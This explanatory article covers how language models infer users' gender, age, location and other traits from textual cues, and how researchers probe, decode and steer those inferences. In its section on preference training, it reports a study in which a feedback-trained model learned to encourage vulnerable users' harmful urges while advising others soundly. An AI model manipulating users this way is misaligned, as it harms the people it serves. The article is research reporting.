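# Implicit user modelling in language models: how a model's guesses about its user change its answers

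## What does it mean for a language model to model its user?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often adjust their answers to the person asking. Sometimes that person has told the model what to take into account, but often the model relies on a guess about them.

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks, "What is the exchange rate with the U.S. dollar?" The question names only one currency, and the model fills in the euro, as if the user were French. If the user mentions Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead, the model answers for Japan. Choi and colleagues see signs of an inference because the answers are consistent with each other (when the same user asks for "the capital", the model replies "Paris") and change when the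 landmark changes.

The evidence for the guess is weak, because an American planning a holiday might also mention the Eiffel Tower. That person would get a useful exchange rate, though for the wrong reason, and a wrong answer about the capital.

A *user attribute* is a property of the person writing, such as age, education, gender, country, politics or intent. A *cue* is anything in the context that a reader could use to guess an attribute. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, give everyday examples such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang phrase "no cap" and a question about playground games. The *user model* is the language model's internal representation of its user's attributes, whether correct or not.

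*Explicit personalization* means changing an answer because of a trait or preference that the user stated or set, as when someone writes "I'm vegetarian" and gets recipes without meat. *Implicit personalization* means changing an answer because of an attribute that the model inferred and the user did not state. One message can lead to both. If a user signs as Ashley, a reply that opens with "Hi Ashley" is explicit personalization because it uses the stated name. If the advice also changes because the model guessed from the name that the user is a woman, that change is implicit personalization.

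Researchers use these words in different ways. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) call personalization "explicit" when it comes from text in the prompt and "implicit" when training has built it into the model, which is a different distinction from the one used here. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalized models affect people over time, uses "second-order personalising" for adaptation to inferred traits. It tested only adaptation to stated traits and identifies adaptation to inferred traits as an important gap.

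Jin, Heil and colleagues introduced the term "implicit personalization" in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (2024). Their opening example is the question "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" suggests that the user is American and means a brown ball, while "colour" suggests a Briton, who probably means a black and white one. A model that did not personalize would mention both. Earlier researchers had studied parts of this behavior under other names, some treating it as better service and others as bias or flattery. Jin and colleagues argued that they were all studying the same process, and proposed a set of moral tests for deciding whether it is acceptable in a given case.

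### Adapting to a user, playing a persona, judging a third party

Implicit user modelling is easy to confuse with role-playing, in which a model takes on a persona, for example when a prompt tells it to answer as a doctor or as a character in a game. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing and personalization, distinguishes the two by whether the persona belongs to the model or to the user. The difference affects what an experiment can show. Telling a model to speak as an elderly woman brings out what it associates with elderly women, but doesn't show how it would write *to* one.

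A model can also discriminate between people it is asked to assess, such as job applicants or borrowers. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) call fairness towards such people "third-person" and fairness towards the user "first-person" in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They point out that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's, whereas much research on algorithmic fairness has dealt with screening. A single request can involve both kinds of fairness. If Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily, the model may react to either name or to the combination, and an experimenter has to vary one name at a time to find out which.

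### The chain from user to answer

Implicit personalization is a causal chain in which a user's attributes leave cues in the text, the model infers an attribute from those cues, and the inferred attribute changes the answer. Jin and colleagues drew the part of this chain inside the model as a graph, where the text leads to a meaning and possibly to a guess about the user's background, and both can affect the answer.

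They then tested it with a *matched comparison*, a test in which two inputs differ only in the cue. They took 1,650 questions whose answers differ between Americans and Britons, and had GPT-4 add words specific to one variety of English. To make the second version, they replaced those words with their counterparts in the other variety, such as "metro" for "tube". All seven models gave significantly different answers to the two versions. The models were GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, two of Vicuna, and Alpaca, all long since superseded.

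This test cannot isolate the model's guess about its user from the rest of the chain. Jin and colleagues thought the interpretability methods of the time could not find the guess inside the model and change it directly, so they changed the wording and kept the meaning fixed. They also concede that the background a model infers may not be the one the testers had in mind.

The chain can go wrong in several places, and the simplest failure is a wrong guess about the user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) shows a simulated conversation in which a male user talks about clothing design and similar hobbies. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, assumes he is a woman, based on a stereotype about those hobbies.

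A correct guess can also do harm. If a model works out that a user is new to programming, it could explain more and assume less, which most beginners would welcome. But it could also give the user code with mistakes, a risk that Choi and colleagues raise, and beginners are the least likely to notice them. A more accurate guess would not help here, because the fault lies in how the model uses the guess.

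A cue can change the answer without the model guessing anything about the user, and this case is the hardest to recognize. "Shibuya" and "yen" often appear together in text, so a model might produce the yen rate from that association alone, without representing the user as someone living in Japan. In a colloquium talk, Viegas (2024) illustrated this problem with the sentence "I own a Rolls-Royce". A classifier applied to the model's internal state labels the user as wealthy, but it may only be detecting that the words are about wealth. Viegas called this the choice between a "world model" and a "word model".

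The two signs in the Eiffel Tower example do not settle that choice, because "Paris" goes with "Eiffel Tower" as readily as "euro" does. Choi and colleagues therefore also require that changing the representation changes the answers before they credit a model with a user model. Although the user gets the same answer either way, the cause matters to anyone who wants to predict what the model will do next, or to stop it, because correcting a belief about the user does nothing if no such belief was involved.

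### How information about the user gets in

Some cues about the user are in the message itself, such as its spelling, dialect and grammar, or its topic, as with the playground question. Others are in earlier turns of the conversation, which a chatbot normally rereads before each reply. Users also paste in documents that describe them, such as a résumé, which usually has a name at the top.

The rest comes from the product around the model. Developers can put text in a system prompt, which comes before the conversation, and Kirk, Liu and colleagues describe this as the usual way for deployed systems to personalize. The text may include custom instructions, a short profile that the user writes, and *memory*, notes about the user that the product keeps and supplies in later conversations. Eloundou and colleagues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats,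 and that the most common single memory was the user's name.

The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, mostly saved a note when the user gave a strong signal, such as an instruction to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes the current method, in which a background process reads many past chats and writes a running summary without the user asking. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. A cue in one conversation can therefore affect an answer in another months later.

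A model can also receive details from the user's account or device. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use an approximate location, derived from the user's internet address, to find local results. In November 2024 the software developer Simon Willison wrote about a user who had got ChatGPT to display what appeared to be part of its system prompt, including a time zone, an internet address and a location in Nanterre, just outside Paris. With Nanterre in the context, the model can use euros in its answer even if the user never mentions the Eiffel Tower. Such an answer falls between the two kinds of personalization, because the user did not state the location and the model did not have to guess it.

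Some guesses about a user come from outside the language model. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a separate model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the times of day the person is active. That estimate can change what a teenager sees, but it is not part of the language model's own user model.

### Training, activations, probes and steering

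Developers train a chatbot's model in two broad stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Each error slightly changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The "9B" in Gemma 2 9B means that it has nine billion weights. The pretrained model can continue a text but is an unreliable assistant.

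In the second stage, developers show the model examples of good replies and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge which of several answers is better, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Eloundou and colleagues illustrate the effect of reinforcement learning with GPT-4o mini and the question "What is 44:4". Before it, the model told a user named Melissa that this was a ratio of adults to infants, and told Anthony that it had to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. One pair of answers is weak evidence because the output varies from run to run, but the measured bias was also smaller after this training across the models and tasks they compared. Choi and colleagues argue that the same stage may also encourage user modelling, because a model that can tell who is judging is more likely to please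 them.

A language model processes text through a stack of *layers*, each of which transforms the output of the one below. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called *activations*. In a model of Gemma's size, each list has several thousand numbers. Older dialogue systems extracted facts about a user and stored them in a separate memory, where a developer could look them up. In a current model, as Neplenbroek and colleagues note, the inferred characteristics are encoded in the activations, which nobody can read directly.

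A *linear probe* is a tool for reading them. Researchers collect activations from conversations in which they know the user's attribute, and fit a simple classifier to predict it. With two groups, the probe computes a score

s = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights and b a constant. A positive score means one group, a negative score the other. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained a probe for each layer and attribute in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They used introductions in which a user either stated the attribute or gave no such information, and followed each with an unfinished sentence of the form "I think the gender of this user is". In all three models the probes reached 100% accuracy before the later half of the layers. That was the easy part, since the probe had only to recover what the user had said. The harder test is to apply the same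 probe to a conversation in which the user has stated nothing.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present. A model could carry a clear trace of the user's age and make no use of it in answering. To find out, researchers turn to *steering*: they change the activations during a run and see whether the output changes. One method adds a chosen direction v to the activations,

h′ = h + αv,

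where α sets the strength. If v points from "man" towards "woman" and the model's clothing advice changes to match, the direction affects the advice. Another method removes a direction instead. With v scaled to length one,

h′ = h − (v · h)v

takes out whatever part of the activations lies along v and leaves the rest alone. Yan and colleagues use removal to test whether a cue loses its influence on film recommendations.

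### The PRISM dataset

Many experiments on user modelling use invented users, whose messages come from templates or from another language model. PRISM is one of the main sources of real users. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asking about their age, gender, education, employment, ethnicity, religion, place of residence, values and what they wanted from an AI system. Of these, 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants wrote their own opening message, rated replies from up to four models, and continued with the model they had rated highest. Two years later, 530 of them returned for *PRISM-X*.

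PRISM links each conversation to the participant's survey answers, so researchers can compare what a model infers about a person with what that person reported. The participants all wrote in English, and they skew White, Western and educated. The models were instructed to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so the conversations are terser than ordinary chatbot use. In about three in five conversations, participants were asked to raise something that reflected their values or that people around them would dispute, and such topics probably reveal more about a person than a request for a recipe. When researchers use PRISM to study a newer model, as Choi and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 8B, the new model reads the replies in the conversation history as its own, although other models wrote them.

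## What can a model tell about a user from ordinary messages, and why does it learn to?

The PRISM participants filled in a survey about themselves, but ordinary chatbot users rarely state such facts. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examined 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the messages contained personal information, most often about work, education or habits. Only 1.5% of those messages gave the user's age, and 0.3% gave their gender. A model that adapts to a user's age or gender therefore usually has to guess it from other information.

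### Why predicting text rewards knowing the author

Most pretraining text carries no description of its author, but the author affects which word comes next. After "I got stuck in the", a Briton is more likely than an American to write "lift". If the text has already used the spelling "colour", a good predictor should therefore raise the probability of "lift". In symbols,

p(next word | text) = Σₐ p(next word | text, a) × p(a | text),

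where a runs over kinds of author. The first factor is how an author of that kind would continue, and the second is how likely it is that such an author wrote the text so far. A model does not have to carry out this sum. But it makes fewer errors if its predictions come close to the result, and for that it needs something that does the work of p(a | text).

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, made a similar argument and tested it on an invented encyclopedia. Some of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of claims, some believed another, and the rest believed both. Each article consisted of ten claims by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network to predict the next claim, then fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal state at the fifth claim. The classifier identified the type of author in 98% of new articles. That is close to the best possible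 result if the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, because in about 2% of articles the author believes both sets but happens to have drawn the first five claims from only one. When Andreas set the network's internal state to the average for one type of author, the network wrote as that type 89% of the time.

Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and it separated positive reviews from negative ones with 92% accuracy. The network learned to detect the writer's opinion through training on prediction alone, though an opinion of a product is very different from a trait such as age.

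Other research supports the idea that knowing who wrote a text helps a model predict its words. *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012) reports that knowing the author of a scientific paper reduced prediction errors when the model had seen little of the paper. *Learning Dynamic Author Representations with Temporal Language Models* (2019) found that information about the author improved neural language models too. If the same holds for chats, a guess about the user is most useful at the start of a conversation, though the model also has the least evidence for it then.

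But not every model makes good use of what it could infer about its user. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, gave Llama 3.1 8B earlier texts by the same author. When they trained the model with those texts, it improved on most of eight tasks, such as estimating a blogger's age or the star rating behind a review. When they only put the texts in the prompt of the chat version, it improved on some tasks and got worse on others.

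### What preference training adds

Choi and colleagues suggest that preference training encourages user modelling. This depends on people disagreeing about what makes a good answer, because if they all agreed, a model could give answers they all liked without telling them apart.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on approval and disapproval from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge, such as taking drugs again. Some had backgrounds that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement to act on the urge. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage their urges while responding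 properly to everyone else.

Williams and colleagues made this easier than it would be in practice by having a model deliberately write telltale backgrounds. Their experiment also assumes that the person giving the feedback is the user. When a paid rater judges a reply to somebody else's message, a guess about the user may reveal little about what the rater wants. The clearest case of a model learning to guess about its user is probably when it is rewarded for agreeing with them, since the message itself often reveals the user's opinion.

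Each pressure has some experimental support. Knowing the author improves prediction, a small network learned to infer who wrote its text, and feedback that differed between users taught an 8B model to tell them apart. But these experiments don't establish that the same pressures explain what today's chatbots infer. A direct test would require training comparable large models with and without each pressure, and none of them did that.

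### How accurate are the guesses?

In *Language Models Model Us* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous researcher eggsyntax gave GPT-3.5 Turbo essays from 2012 profiles on the dating site OkCupid. The model saw about 300 words per person and had to choose an answer about the writer from a short list, such as "male" or "female". The correct answers came from the profiles. Most tests used 300 profiles.

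| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% |
| College education | 55.6% | 79% |
| Age (up to 30, or over) | 53.2% | 66% |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% |

The last row shows why accuracy should be compared with the *base rate*, the share of people in the most common group. The model was right about sexuality for 67% of people, about the same as for age. Somebody who ignored the essays and answered "straight" every time would have been right for 93%. The model fell far below that because it labelled at least a quarter of the sample gay or bisexual when they were straight.

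The model had still picked up some information about sexuality from the essays, but its guesses were far too confident. eggsyntax also scored the probabilities that the model gave to each answer, and after a correction for miscalibration, these predicted sexuality better than the population's proportions did.

Dating essays are an easy test, because people write them to describe themselves. When eggsyntax removed essays containing words that gave away the author's gender, the model's accuracy at guessing gender fell only from 90% to 88%. Its accuracy was 80% on student essays, which were about set topics and too recent to be in its training data.

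In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how well nine models could infer eight attributes, including location, income and relationship status, from the public comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and the right answer was among its top three guesses 95.2% of the time. Accuracy seemed to increase with model size, as Llama 2 got 51% right in its 7B version and 66% in its 70B version.

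In one of Staab and colleagues' examples, a commuter complains of getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 guessed that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. Ordinary anonymization leaves cues like this in place. After the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that removed place names, ages and similar details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

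The labels behind the 85.5% came from Staab and colleagues, though, not from the Reddit users themselves. The researchers read the comments and recorded the attributes they could find, with help from web searches and the names of the forums. They then tested the models only on the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for 520 people and eight attributes. The score therefore covers only attributes that a careful human could already work out, in forums chosen because people were likely to reveal such things there. The result shows that GPT-4 could do much of a human investigator's work, but it does not give the chance that a model is right about a random user.

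GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, and eggsyntax has since called for a replication on newer models. Later studies use different texts and questions, so we can't use their scores to measure how much the guessing has improved. Zaman and Garimella's study is the closest to everyday use. They removed messages in which users stated their demographics, then asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer the gender, country and age group of 1,057 people from the rest of their ChatGPT histories. They scored it by weighted F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms in each group. The model scored 0.76 for gender, 0.86 for country and 0.51 for age group. Always guessing the most common group would have scored 0.52, 0.26 and 0.23.

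For gender, that gap looks smaller when measured by plain accuracy. Always answering "male" would be right 66% of the time, since 697 of the 1,057 users were men, and the model's results work out to about 76%. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women. It identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. In explaining its guesses, it often cited technical questions as a sign that a user was a man, and fluent English as a sign that a user was American. Some of its success in guessing countries came from Brazilians writing in Portuguese.

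These histories contained roughly a thousand messages per person. A single conversation gives a model much less evidence. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K2.6, a large 2026 model, on PRISM conversations. The model beat the baseline of always guessing the most common group for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

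How well a model guesses also depends on what it is guessing. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking's inferences scored highly in 90% of cases for the languages a user knows and 80% for interests, but 67% for place of residence and 45% for family composition. Users often reveal their languages and interests in their messages but may never mention their family.

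For a number such as age, the equivalent of guessing the most common group is to guess the median for everyone. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) used this baseline for 300 invented authors. Guessing the median was off by 11.3 years on average, and a predictor that read part of a Qwen model's internal state was off by 6.6 years. The predictor was clearly better, but still too imprecise to tell a 17-year-old from a 20-year-old.

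### One cue at a time

All the tests that ask the model to guess share a weakness, because nobody asks it to guess in an ordinary chat. As eggsyntax points out, the model may also treat its current user differently from whoever wrote a text it has been given. Probes can detect guesses that the model hasn't stated. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti Morales (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on conversations in which users stated their demographics, then applied them to conversations in which users gave only a name or an occupation. In Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo 2 1B, the probes' readings of gender and race from names matched census data, and their readings from occupations followed workforce statistics. Such guesses will often be right about a group but wrong about an individual user, such as a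 male nurse.

*What gives you away*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, describes an attempt to measure many cues separately. The experimenter made 520 matched pairs from 48 neutral messages about everyday topics, changing one feature at a time. Probes on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model from 2024, then read the user's apparent gender, age, education, socioeconomic status and mood.

The gender probe started from a strong assumption. It gave a neutral question a 0.94 probability of coming from a man, and "my wife and I" raised that only to 0.95. "As a dad of three" gave 0.996, but "as a mum of three" gave only about 0.5 for male, which looks absurd until one converts the probabilities back into the probe's score s, using

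p(male) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

The neutral question has a score of about 2.75. "Dad of three" adds 2.75, and "mum of three" subtracts 2.75, which leaves zero, or even odds. The two phrases shift the score by the same amount in opposite directions, but this is hard to see because the neutral score is already well above zero.

Adding one emoji shifted the gender score more, relative to random edits, than any other change. But the average shift was 0.62, which by the same arithmetic would take a neutral message from 0.94 to 0.89, still firmly male. The prediction flipped in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Some shifts were much larger. Adding an emoji to a question about staying calm during turbulence moved the score from 0.88 male to 0.90 female, and the reply became more reassuring. In this single example, the extra reassurance disappeared when the experimenter steered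 the model's gender prediction back to male.

To see how the cues combine, take an invented message: "my wife and i need the cheapest parking near my office, i always get stuck at the hook turn 😊". A human reader might picture a married man in Melbourne who has a job and watches his spending. The 3B model's probes would probably give a different picture:

- **"my wife and i"** barely changes the gender reading, which starts out male anyway.
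- **"cheapest"** pushes the reading of socioeconomic status down, but usually not far enough to change the category. Budget words did that in 1 of 16 pairs, while luxury words such as "five-star" did it in 6 of 10.
- **The lowercase letters and missing full stop** make the user look less educated. Changes of this kind lowered the education category in 7% of pairs.
- **The emoji** has the widest effect. It changed the predicted mood in 50% of pairs and the socioeconomic category in 25%, and it could turn the man into a woman.
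- **"hook turn"** points to a place, which none of the five probes reads. GPT-4 recognized the clue when Staab and colleagues asked, but a 3B model may not.

The experiment changed one feature at a time, so these effects cannot simply be added up. The experimenter suggests that the difference between "cheapest" and "five-star" may come from the training text or from the people who rated answers. But the model may respond to both words about equally, since the number of flips also depends on how close the neutral message was to the boundary between categories.

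Such a probe seems fairly reliable in showing which way a cue shifts its reading of the user. The experimenter trained new probes on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and in all three, each of the main cues shifted the reading in the same direction as in the first model. The sizes of the shifts varied, and in two of the three the emoji's effect on the gender reading was less than half as strong as in the first model.

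The starting point, a male default, is more doubtful. A commenter asked whether it came from the probe rather than the model. When the experimenter asked the model directly for the user's gender after one neutral message, its answer was male 78% of the time, compared with 85% for the probe in the same follow-up. So the model does seem to lean male, and the probe may exaggerate this. But a male lean cannot explain why the probe rated "my husband and I" as more male than "my wife and I", although it rated "I have a husband" as female. In the first phrase, the probe may be reacting to a male word regardless of whom it describes, which is the "word model" that Viegas warned about.

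High accuracy in training does not rule this out. The probes follow a design that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, with reported accuracies of 94% to 98% on Llama 2 Chat. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) reached 92% to 98% without looking inside the model, using a simple classifier that counted short sequences in the conversation's text. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, and the text was meant to reveal that attribute, so the words alone were almost enough to identify it. Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user. They also don't show how often the probe would be right about real people, who do not write to make their age or income obvious.

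## How do researchers find out what a model believes about its user?

Researchers have no ground truth for what a model believes about its user. PRISM records what participants said about themselves, but the model may have guessed wrong. Asking the model is also unreliable, because it may not report a guess it has made, or may form one only when asked.

One PRISM participant, a man, asked how to earn extra money to reduce his credit card debt, and then how to stop overspending when he lacked the willpower. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B inferred that he was a woman. A tool that read "male" from the model's activations would then misreport the model's belief, even though its reading matched the user's gender.

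"Belief" here is shorthand for whatever in the model makes its answers fit one kind of user. In a study that the research lab Transluce published in November 2025, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single "true" representation to find. They judge a method mainly by how well it predicts the model's behavior.

### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask, "What gender do you think I am?" This works only if the model can report its belief and does so. A commenter on *What gives you away* sometimes asks Claude to guess, and usually gets 50/50 odds on gender. Claude could give that reply whether it has no leaning or has learned in training not to state one.

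Giving the model a list of answers to choose from makes hedging harder, but the order of the options can affect its choice. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested 13 user attributes, asking about each in several wordings and rotating the options. On average, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B failed to pick an option in less than 5% of cases. The highest failure rate was 14.4%, when Llama was asked about the user's politics. Between 72% and 78% of the answers matched the most common answer to the same question, so about a quarter depended on the wording or the order.

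Asking the model about its user can also produce a guess that played no part in the earlier answer. The budgeting advice may not have depended on the user's gender, but the model can still guess a gender if asked.

Some evidence suggests that asking a model directly works better with stronger models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inferred models' beliefs about the probability of an event from many different responses. For the best models, one direct question recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive power, but for weak models it recovered much less. This result may not extend to beliefs about users, because developers have more reason to discourage a model from guessing a stranger's gender than from estimating the probability of an event.

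### Training a probe on the truth

Researchers can use a linear probe when a model often doesn't answer direct questions about its user, but they usually train the probe on users' true or intended attributes. Chen and colleagues did this for TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows users what the model seems to assume about them. Training a probe this way assumes that the model's belief matches the label. That is reasonable if the user has written "I'm a woman", but much less so in the PRISM dataset, where the cues are faint.

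For the man with the credit card debt, the label is "male". Training therefore teaches the probe to use any pattern in the activations that correlates with male users, whether or not the model's answers depend on it. Such a probe could predict users' genders more accurately than the model does and still be a poor measure of what the model infers. A probe trained on explicit statements may also fail on ordinary conversations. Holmov and colleagues are more pessimistic about this than Bouchaud and Ramaciotti.

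Holmov and colleagues train their own probes on the model's multiple-choice answers instead of the facts about the user. The probes are therefore trained to predict what the model believes, but they will also misstate or miss any beliefs that the answers misstate or leave out.

### Judging the belief from the model's answers

Choi and colleagues inferred a model's belief about its user from what the model does. They gave it follow-up questions that it could answer well only by assuming something about the user, such as "Where can I renew my driver's license?" If the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. They call this assumption the model's *revealed belief*.

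To measure it, they have the model answer the question N times. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, then acts as a judge. It reads each answer and chooses which value of the attribute the answer assumed, or "none of the above". The judge does this m times per answer with the options in different orders, and each time it gives a probability for every option. The revealed belief is the average:

p(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(a)

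Here pᵢⱼ(a) is the probability the judge assigns to value a when it reads answer i with the options in order j. Suppose a user asks what to wear to a friend's wedding, and the judge reads two answers, each with the options in two orders. The judge gives "non-binary" a probability of zero every time.

| Answer | Order | Female | Male | None of the above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You should wear a dress" | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
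| "You should wear a dress" | 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "Check the dress code" | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| "Check the dress code" | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| **Average** | | **0.525** | **0.05** | **0.425** |

The revealed belief is "female", but only by a small margin. It might be a default that the model applies to every user, just as Llama tends to assume its users are in the United States. When building their training data, Choi and colleagues therefore also ran each question with no information about the user. They accepted a belief only if its probability exceeded that baseline by more than 0.01. If the model's baseline for "female" were 0.52, the wedding example would not meet this threshold.

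This method assumes that the follow-up question reveals a belief without creating one, which is hard to ensure. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. But *What gives you away* found that the smaller Llama 3.2 3B leaned male when asked directly about the user's gender, so the apparent default may depend on the question as well as the model.

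For the PRISM conversations, Choi and colleagues found only two requests that worked, one for a Wikipedia-style biography box about the user and one for the user's obituary. Both worked only for gender in Llama 3.1 8B, and no request worked for the 70B version or for any other attribute. Revealed belief is probably the best definition of the target, but Choi and colleagues could measure it on real conversations only in this one case.

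### Training a second model to read the activations

Choi and colleagues wanted to read what the model believed about its user without generating all those answers. They trained a *decoder*, a second language model that takes in the first model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary words. The general method, called LatentQA, already existed. Their contribution was to apply it to beliefs about users, which required examples where they knew what the model believed.

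Choi and colleagues built a dataset called SynthSys, which covers 80 user attributes, each with 3 to 20 possible values. Each example pairs a system prompt that reveals an attribute with a user's question whose answer depends on it. For example, one system prompt describes someone who exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. The researchers kept an example only if the belief the model revealed matched the intended value. For Llama 3.1 8B, 78,964 of 399,232 examples passed, and for the 70B version, 109,514 of 421,632 passed. Some of the rejected examples were poor, but in others the model had the information and did not visibly use it.

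The decoder starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will read. It receives those activations in place of a row of question marks, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's gender is?", and training rewards answers that agree with the revealed belief. The activations come only from the user's message, so the decoder cannot look up the attribute in the system prompt and has to find what the model carried over into its processing of that message. Unlike a probe, the decoder can take questions about attributes not in its training data. Choi and colleagues held back six attributes, including gender, to test this.

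They set two criteria for success. *Consistency* means that the decoder's reading matches the revealed belief. *Control* means that if researchers change the activations until the reading goes from "female" to "male", the model's answers change too, for example from recommending a dress to a suit. Control is meant to rule out a mere correlation.

To test consistency on PRISM, the researchers used the conversations in which the biography box and the obituary agreed on the user's gender, even if both were wrong. With Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder matched participants' reported gender 61% of the time, against 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on participants' true genders did. A decoder that reads the model's belief should match that belief more often than it matches the truth, as this one did. But it still missed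 the revealed belief in more than a quarter of the conversations, even though they were chosen because the model's belief seemed clear.

For the 70B model, Choi and colleagues could compare each method's answers only with the user's true gender. The decoder scored 0.47, open-ended questions 0.26 and multiple-choice questions 0.06. Guessing "male" or "female" at random would be right about half the time, so 0.47 is no evidence that the decoder reads gender well. The multiple-choice score is far too low to be explained by guessing, so the model was probably avoiding both of these answers.

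Choi and colleagues suggest that asking a model about its user may become less reliable as models improve. However, two models from one family are weak evidence of a trend, and gender is an unusually sensitive topic. For other attributes, multiple-choice questions often worked well with the 8B model.

A more basic objection is that the decoder might be making its own guess about the user. Activations retain much of the text that produced them, so a decoder could recover the conversation and then judge the user as any reader would. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested LatentQA decoders on earlier benchmarks with questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder averaged 64%, and so did the ordinary model when it read the text without activations. With Ministral 8B, the decoder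 averaged 61% and the ordinary model reading the text averaged 68%. The problem is easy to miss when the decoder is a copy of the model it reads, because the two tend to make the same guesses.

One of Choi and colleagues' experiments gives some evidence that the decoder does more than recover the text of a user's message. They found small groups of neurons (individual units in the network) that influence which country Llama 3.1 8B assigns to a user, with 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They then took messages that implied one country, such as one about starting the day with kimchi stew, and turned up the neurons for another. The model's answers shifted towards the new country, and the decoder's readings followed fairly closely. Because the text hadn't changed, a decoder that only recovered the text would have kept giving the original country.

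Several of the same researchers later built a decoder that is less able to make things up. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) first compress the activations into a short list of concepts, and the decoder has to answer from that list.

### Why a good reading can be useless for steering

Choi and colleagues compared a decoder that reads all of the 8B model's layers with one that reads only layer 15, near the middle. Neither was clearly better at reading the model's activations. They also used each decoder to steer the model, adjusting the activations in 20 small steps that each made the decoder more likely to give a chosen answer. The all-layer decoder's answer changed almost at once, and the model's own answers changed more gradually. The single-layer decoder's answer also changed, but the model's answers changed much less.

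A likely explanation is that reading a belief requires only one reliable trace of it, while steering requires changing the traces that the rest of the computation uses. By layer 15, the tokens where the reply begins have already picked up information from the user's message, so changing the message's activations at that layer is too late to remove it. The 20 steps may also find a change that alters the decoder's output but has little effect on the model.

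The single-layer decoder followed the neuron experiment as well as the all-layer one, so its readings stayed accurate when something else changed the belief. Reading more layers is not enough on its own to make steering work, since another version that took different internal quantities from every layer also read the belief accurately but steered the model badly.

Holmov and colleagues found a similar gap with a method designed for both jobs. They compressed the model's activations after a conversation into 128 numbers, then converted these into a form they could add to the activations of a copy of the model that was not given the conversation. They trained both steps until the copy gave the same answers about the user as the original.

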